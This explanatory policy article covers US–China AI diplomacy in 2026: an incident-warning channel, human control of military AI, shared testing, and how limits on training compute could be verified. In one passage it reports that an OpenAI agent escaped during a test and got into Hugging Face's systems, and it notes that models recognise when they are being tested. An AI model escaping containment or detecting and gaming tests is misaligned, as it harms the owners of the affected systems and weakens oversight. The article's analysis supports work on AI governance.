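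On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in a speech in New York that the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as saying that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences.

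Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi said their countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep it under human control, according to the Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" at the same summit. A day later he told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Trump's statements are consistent if he objects to global rules but not to a private deal with China.

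### What the two governments have agreed so far

Officials have met for the dialogue, but the incident channel may not be working yet. Both governments announced the channel in September. In November, however, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described a notification mechanism that they had agreed in principle to explore, with its scope and operation still unclear.

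The American side expects an exchange of testing practices. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, criticises China for not setting out a clear agenda for the dialogue, which leaves the United States to shape it. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, did name one aim in September, which was to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Neither government has announced any limit on how large a model its companies may train or how fast they may develop new ones.

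Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that people must take part in military decisions involving AI, though VOA points out that neither government put this in a written statement. The understanding would go further than the one in 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

How much further the agreement goes is unclear, because Bessent described it in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. If a general approved an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, that would break the first version but not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep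 humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

### What an incident warning could do

Tsinghua CISS gives a recent example of why China and the United States need to communicate. An OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during a test and got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. If an agent like this attacked a bank in Shenzhen, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American computers and might suspect the US military. In a quick call, they could learn that it was an accident and which internet addresses to block.

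The Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe the call, since a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Technical details would help. If they let the bank stop the attack within minutes, that would be good evidence that the caller was sincere. Economic officials from both countries discussed early warnings of this kind in New York before the September summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

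Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. If governments reported only incidents that had already caused harm, some warnings would come too late to stop it from spreading. But if they reported every failed test, officials would soon ignore the warnings. Governments would also need to get the information from companies, which may take days to work out what happened.

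An AI channel between the US and China, which some people have compared to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, is useful only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. An AI channel might do better if technical staff used it every week for minor matters, because they could then keep talking when their leaders were not.

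### Six possible agreements compared

The table lists the measures roughly in order of how much trust they need, starting with the least. "Non-state groups" means terrorists, criminals and others who act without a government. Mutual recognition of audits means that one country's regulator accepts another's safety check of a model instead of repeating it.

| Measure | Who must take part | What they must disclose | How others could detect cheating | Effect of separate supply chains |
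|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Both governments and their developers | That a failure happened and how to contain it | Only if the harm shows up elsewhere | Small |
| Shared testing methods | The bodies that test models in each country | How the tests work, but not the models | Hard to detect, but there is little to gain | Small, since most tests work on any chips |
| Keeping dangerous models from non-state groups | Every country with a capable developer | Security standards, and any thefts of models | Test published models and look for leaked copies | Moderate: each government must police its own companies |
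| Mutual recognition of audits | Regulators and auditors in each market | Audit methods and detailed results | Repeat a sample of the audits | Moderate: auditors must understand both sets of hardware and software |
| Verified limits on large training runs | Every country with enough chips, and all chip makers | Where the chips are and what they are doing | Chip records, inspections and reports from the chips | Large: no single country can count all the chips |
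| Joint slowdown | All frontier developers and their governments | The same, plus research plans and results | The same, though research that needs few chips could stay hidden | Large: either side can carry on without the other |

Testing methods are a good subject for early cooperation because the United States and China each already have an organisation that could take part. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, and a group of Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025. The two could share how they tell whether a model has recognised that it is being tested, which is a growing problem for both. They would probably keep some test questions secret, because a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain dangerous information, and a developer that saw the questions could train its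 model to pass.

At present the United States can learn more from testing the other country's models on its own than China can. The American centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025 without China's help, because anyone can download them. Chinese officials cannot download Anthropic's models. China therefore has more to gain from shared results, while the United States has more to gain from persuading Chinese developers to test their models before releasing them.

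The American and Chinese governments both say they want to prevent misuse, but they disagree about where the danger comes from. Bessent said that American laboratories must stay ahead because "dangerous" Chinese models were already being used in cyberattacks. A ban on publishing such models would mainly restrict Chinese companies. China might accept one if American companies also had to protect their private models against theft, since a stolen model would be as dangerous as a published one.

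Mutual recognition of audits has been slow even between allies. In 1998, the European Union and the United States signed an agreement meant to let each rely on the other's inspections of medicine factories. It became fully usable for human medicines only in 2019, after each side had spent years checking the other's inspectors. Mutual recognition would be harder for AI audits, because AI systems change faster than medicine factories and there is no comparable agreement on what makes them safe.

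### How large a training run would need to be to break a limit

A limit on training needs a number. Suppose governments banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations without outside testing, the amount of computing at which California's law on frontier models begins to apply. An operation here is one addition or multiplication, and the total for a run is:

operations = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

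An Nvidia H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a format common for training. Developers typically use around 40 per cent of that, because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take about 2.9 million days on one chip, or 100 days on 29,000 chips. With cooling, those chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts.

To verify the limit, governments would have to be confident that nobody could use 29,000 chips for 100 days without their knowledge. A cheat willing to wait 300 days would need fewer than 10,000 chips. Three methods could help, and each covers a weakness in the others.

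### Counting the chips

The first step is to record every advanced chip when it leaves the factory. Each chip has a serial number, so its maker could enter it in a register with the name of the buyer. The buyer would report where it installed the chip and whether it later sold or scrapped it. Inspectors could then visit a random sample of addresses to check whether the chips were there. This is practical because almost all new chips would come from a few factories.

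Parts of such a register already exist. Nvidia knows its direct customers, and American export rules require some suppliers to record who owns the companies that rent their chips. But these records have gaps, and no international register combines them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all of them were as fast as an H200, 140,000 chips would be enough for nearly five forbidden runs at once.

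Separate supply chains widen the gap. American officials could help count chips made in Taiwan, but only China could provide reliable records for chips that Huawei has made in China. Outsiders can estimate Huawei's output from its factories' equipment and from chips they buy and take apart, but an estimate off by 30,000 chips would be useless for this purpose. A register would also have to include millions of older chips whose owners never had to report them.

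### Inspecting data centres

Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment and power lines, but they cannot show what its computers are doing. The forbidden training run needs 40 megawatts, a fifth of the capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus's first stage, so a cheat could hide it inside a site with many legitimate customers.

Inspectors inside the building could check the chips against the register and look at how cables connect them. Training a large model needs very fast links between thousands of chips, whereas answering users' questions usually takes much smaller groups. If the owner claimed that a hall of 30,000 tightly connected chips only ran a customer service chatbot, inspectors would have good reason to question that.

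They would then need to verify what the chips had been used for. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed that developers keep regular copies of a model as it trains, along with the data it trained on. An inspector could pick one copy, repeat the next hour of training and check whether the result matched the next copy. For a run of 100 days, repeating 30 randomly chosen hours would take just over 1 per cent of the original computing time and give a 96 per cent chance of catching a developer that had faked a tenth of the record. If accurate records accounted for all the time on every chip, the developer could not have used any of them for a secret run.

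This method is far from ready. Repeating a training run on different chips can give slightly different numbers, so inspectors would have to allow for small mismatches without letting a forgery through. They would also need access to the model and its data, which are the company's most valuable secrets. Inspectors could protect these by running the checks inside the data centre, on computers that both sides have examined and that can send out only a pass or a fail. Researchers have tested parts of this method on small models, but no government has shown that it works on a frontier training run, and no international body has the right to inspect an AI data centre.

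### Reports from the chips themselves

Inspectors can't be everywhere, so researchers have proposed chips that report on their own use. The maker would build a secret key into each chip. The chip would count its operations and use the key to sign a regular report, which anyone could check but nobody without the key could forge. If activity suddenly rose on thousands of connected chips, inspectors would know where to go.

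Some of this technology is already on sale. Recent Nvidia chips can sign a statement of their identity and software, which banks and hospitals use to confirm that their data is going to a genuine chip. Nvidia also said in December 2025 that it had built optional software to estimate where a chip is. The estimate is based on how quickly the chip answers a server. A signal in an optical cable travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 thousandths of a second must be within about 1,000 kilometres of it. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away but can't make it seem closer.

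But the chips on sale do not report whether they are training a model or how much computing they have done over the whole training run. New software might add this to some chips, but older ones would have to be replaced or monitored in another way. The keys are also vulnerable. In October 2025 university researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract keys from some of the main processors that work alongside Nvidia's AI chips, which also let them bypass protections on the AI chips. They needed physical access to the machine, but a government that wanted to cheat would have that in its own data centres.

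China would also object on security grounds. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market, after American politicians had proposed tracking exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any "back doors". A chip that reported to the American government would confirm the regulator's fears, and the American government would have the same objection to one that reported to China. The two governments could instead design the reporting equipment together, or attach it to the cables outside the chip, where each could examine it, though this would take years.

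### What a verified limit would still miss

Even if computing could be counted perfectly, a fixed limit would weaken over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a training run of 10²⁶ operations could produce a model that would previously have needed eight times as many. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would then have to check more data centres, including smaller ones.

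A developer can also improve a finished model by having it attempt many problems and learn from its successes. Most of the computing is then used to produce answers, which looks much like ordinary use. An agreement would miss this if it counted only the original training, but counting all computing would require inspectors to watch almost every large data centre.

Imperfect verification can still be useful. If each government thought it had an 80 per cent chance of catching the other within a few months, cheating might not be worth the risk, provided that a few months' lead could not be decisive. With current methods, neither could be that confident, mainly because neither has a reliable count of the other's chips.

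### Proposals to slow down

Some people in the industry and in politics want AI to develop more slowly. In an essay on 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than them. VOA reports that he urged researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, shared his essay and went much further, calling on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and to ban superintelligence.

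Congress could order such a pause without any agreement with China. Supporters can argue that the United States is far enough ahead to pause, and that it should not build something it cannot control just because someone else might. Opponents can object that Chinese developers would keep going and eventually catch up. A joint slowdown would avoid this, but it would need much more verification. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the Californian threshold. It would also make owners register any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. Two ordinary servers hold 16 such chips, so the rule would cover many universities and small companies.

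The Trump administration objects to an AI slowdown mainly because it expects the leading country to win. Trump told reporters in November, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In September he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This is a reason not to stop alone, but it is a weaker argument against a slowdown that China verifiably joined, because the United States would then keep its lead, although it would wait longer for AI's economic and medical benefits.

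The Chinese government speaks more favourably about safety but has not proposed slowing down either. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, told Global Times that the United States seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its advantage. A freeze at current levels would do both. The same newspaper dismisses three-way nuclear arms talks as unfair because China has far fewer weapons than the United States and Russia. Beijing could easily make the same argument about chips.

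Who would object to a slowdown depends on its design. Suppose the largest American training run uses 100 units of computing and the largest Chinese run uses 40. A freeze at current levels would keep the United States ahead by 60 units. A common ceiling of 100 would prevent larger American runs immediately but let China catch up. Washington would presumably prefer the freeze and Beijing the ceiling. A compromise of, say, 100 for the United States and 70 for China might be acceptable to both, but only if each trusted the other's figures.

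### A deal between the two powers first

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a deal between the two countries alone could cover much of the danger. They could also reach it quickly. The incident channel was announced only about four months after the May summit, though it required little of either side.

A deal like this would leave out most countries, including those that would suffer if a model failed. It might also have an important gap if developers elsewhere caught up, or if American and Chinese companies trained their models in third countries. Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he meant it, fewer countries would need to accept inspectors, but the policy would conflict with the plans for Abu Dhabi.

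A deal between the two powers would also depend heavily on relations between their leaders. "As long as you and I are in charge," Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "we are never going to have a problem." Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told The Straits Times that frequent summits are valuable only if they create institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. Because Bessent negotiates on both trade and AI, either side could easily suspend the AI talks during a tariff dispute. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so such a dispute may come soon.

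### A treaty through the United Nations

The UN could include countries that use AI but don't build it, and they would probably see a rule they helped write as fairer. It could also keep a neutral register of chips or incidents. The UN is the best route for matters that need wide participation, such as stopping criminals from moving a dangerous model to whichever country has the weakest laws.

A global treaty on AI would be slow to agree and bring into force. Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade before opening it for signature in 1993, and it took effect only in 1997. Enforcement would also be weak, because the United States and China can each veto action by the UN Security Council. Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes American support unlikely for now. The existing UN bodies on AI can only assess evidence and host discussions.

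The UN could still be useful without its own treaty. If the two powers agreed on a format for incident warnings, they could invite other countries to use it through the UN. Brazil, for example, would learn about a fault in a model that its hospitals use, even though it had no part in the original deal. But a warning can reveal a weakness that attackers could exploit, so the two powers might share it with fewer countries than need it.

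### Regional groups that connect later

Countries could also start in smaller groups and link their rules afterwards. The European Union already has a law on AI, and South-East Asian countries have voluntary guidelines. Each group could try its own approach to testing or reporting, then recognise the others' results where they proved reliable. No government would have to wait for the United States and China to agree, and a mistake in one region's rules would not spread to the whole world.

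This route suits everyday uses of AI much better than frontier training. A group of countries without frontier developers can keep frontier models out of its market, but it cannot inspect a training run in California or Hangzhou. Some American companies accept the European Union's conditions because its market is so large. Smaller groups have less influence, and developers might not offer their newest models there.

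The rules could also become rival standards, because companies and auditors that had adapted to one set would resist switching to another. If the American and Chinese coalitions each adopted their own standards, a country might have to choose between them when it bought a model, and merging the two systems later would be expensive.

Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing early on a few small things, such as how to describe an incident or record a test result. The two powers could then use the same forms, and regulators in Nairobi and Berlin could read each other's reports even if they disagreed about what a developer should do next.
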